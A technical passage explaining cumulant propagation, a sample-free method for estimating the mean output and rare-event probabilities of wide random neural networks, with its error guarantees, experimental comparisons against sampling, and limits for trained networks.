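With one hidden ReLU layer, sampling is unnecessary. If $w_j$ is the weight vector of neuron $j$ and $x$ is a standard Gaussian input, then $w_j\cdot x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|w_j\|$, and

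$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\big]=\frac{\|w_j\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Multiplying these means by the outgoing weights gives the exact mean output, using about as much computation as one run through the network. From the second hidden layer on, the neurons are no longer exactly Gaussian over the inputs, so an approximation is needed.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, carries a description of each layer's distribution forward to the next. In its second-order version the description consists of a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

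1. Start with the input distribution, where $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity.
2. At a weight matrix $W$, replace $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. At an activation, treat each neuron as a Gaussian with its current mean and variance, and calculate the mean and variance of its value after the activation. For two different neurons, multiply their covariance by the average slope of the activation at each.
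4. Repeat through all the layers and return the final mean.

Higher-order versions also track joint cumulants of three or more neurons, which are zero for a Gaussian vector. The algorithm carries these cumulants through an activation function by expanding the function in Hermite polynomials and dropping the high-order terms.

That truncation is harmless for different neurons, because their covariance is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$ and its powers are small. But a neuron's covariance with itself is of order one, so the dropped terms do not shrink as the width grows. Wu and colleagues compute quantities with repeated neurons separately, from expansions of powers of the activation. For odd orders they also track one extra number, a sum over cumulants of the next order. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer fell with width.

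### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Each run takes of order $n^2$ operations at a fixed depth, so the total is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Cumulant propagation of order $K$ has a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$, and its basic version takes of order $n^{K+1}$ operations. At $K=2$, it takes about as many operations as $n$ sampling runs, but its mean squared error is of order $1/n^2$ rather than $1/n$.

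The guarantee for arbitrary tolerances is weaker because the order has to be a whole number. If the tolerance $\varepsilon^2$ is just below $1/n^{K-1}$, order $K-1$ is not quite enough, and order $K$ takes as long as sampling. In the worst case, the basic version is therefore only as fast as sampling. For $K\ge3$, a factorised representation of the highest cumulants saves another factor of $n$. With it, Wu and colleagues prove a running time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is $n$ times faster than sampling, for tolerances $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, down to any fixed power of $1/n$.

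The proof covers polynomial activations at a fixed depth, and the mean squared error is averaged over random weights as the width goes to infinity. The constants are not explicit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth like $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. The distance to a Gaussian over random weights also depends on the ratio $L/n$. Sampling error does not grow with depth.

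They tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and orders 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. About 17 billion samples per network served as the true value. At width 256 and equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the factorised versions had these results:

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
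| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger than sampling's at order 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, behaved much like ReLU networks. The method did poorly in narrow networks, and raising the order could make it worse.

Counting arithmetic operations favours the algorithms over sampling, because the count assumes efficient routines for symmetric tensors that the actual code lacks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, reports that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by actual running time, though they still do better with two hidden layers. The team attributes the gap mainly to slow code for a small share of the operations and expects that better code would close much of it.

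The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron in the fourth hidden layer receives a value above 3, again at width 256. Cumulant propagation at order 3 used about as much compute as 5,695 samples. If the event never occurs in that many samples, the rule of three gives an upper bound of only about 0.0005 on its probability. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent for probabilities near $2\times10^{-6}$, and it was more accurate than the other methods down to about $2\times10^{-8}$. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. Fitting a Gaussian to the sampled mean and variance did worse than cumulant propagation, mostly because it ignores the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, but less than propagating it through the network.

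### Why this is not a certificate for one network

A certificate would be a number computed from a network's weights that provably bounds that network's error. As ARC points out, the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width. Even with explicit constants, a bound on the average error over random weights would allow some networks to have errors larger than the bound. If the root mean square error were 0.001, up to 1 percent of networks could have an error above 0.01.

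Unlike a failed confidence interval, such an exception can't be detected by repeating the calculation. Someone who doubts a sampled estimate can draw new samples from the same network, and the new error will be independent of the old one. Cumulant propagation is deterministic, so running it again on the same weights returns the same wrong answer. To detect the error, a user would have to sample, or run a higher order and hope that it is more accurate.

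Training makes exceptions more likely, since it selects weights for their effect on the output. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian description and adds its lowest-order corrections, but particular high-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using gradients of the propagated error estimate. This worked, but slightly less well than stochastic gradient descent with similar computation per step. They suggest two possible reasons: the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and its errors are systematic, so they don't average out over many steps as sampling noise does.

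One proposal for trained networks is to treat the weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random remainder. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need extra "advice", updated at each training step, that identifies the important high-order terms. Neither idea is a working method yet. Even for random weights, it remains open whether a sample-free method can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when width stays fixed and the tolerance goes to zero.

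Hoeffding's inequality applies to a trained network of any width and depth, for any event and any input distribution that a user can sample from, but very rare events require too many samples for it to be practical.
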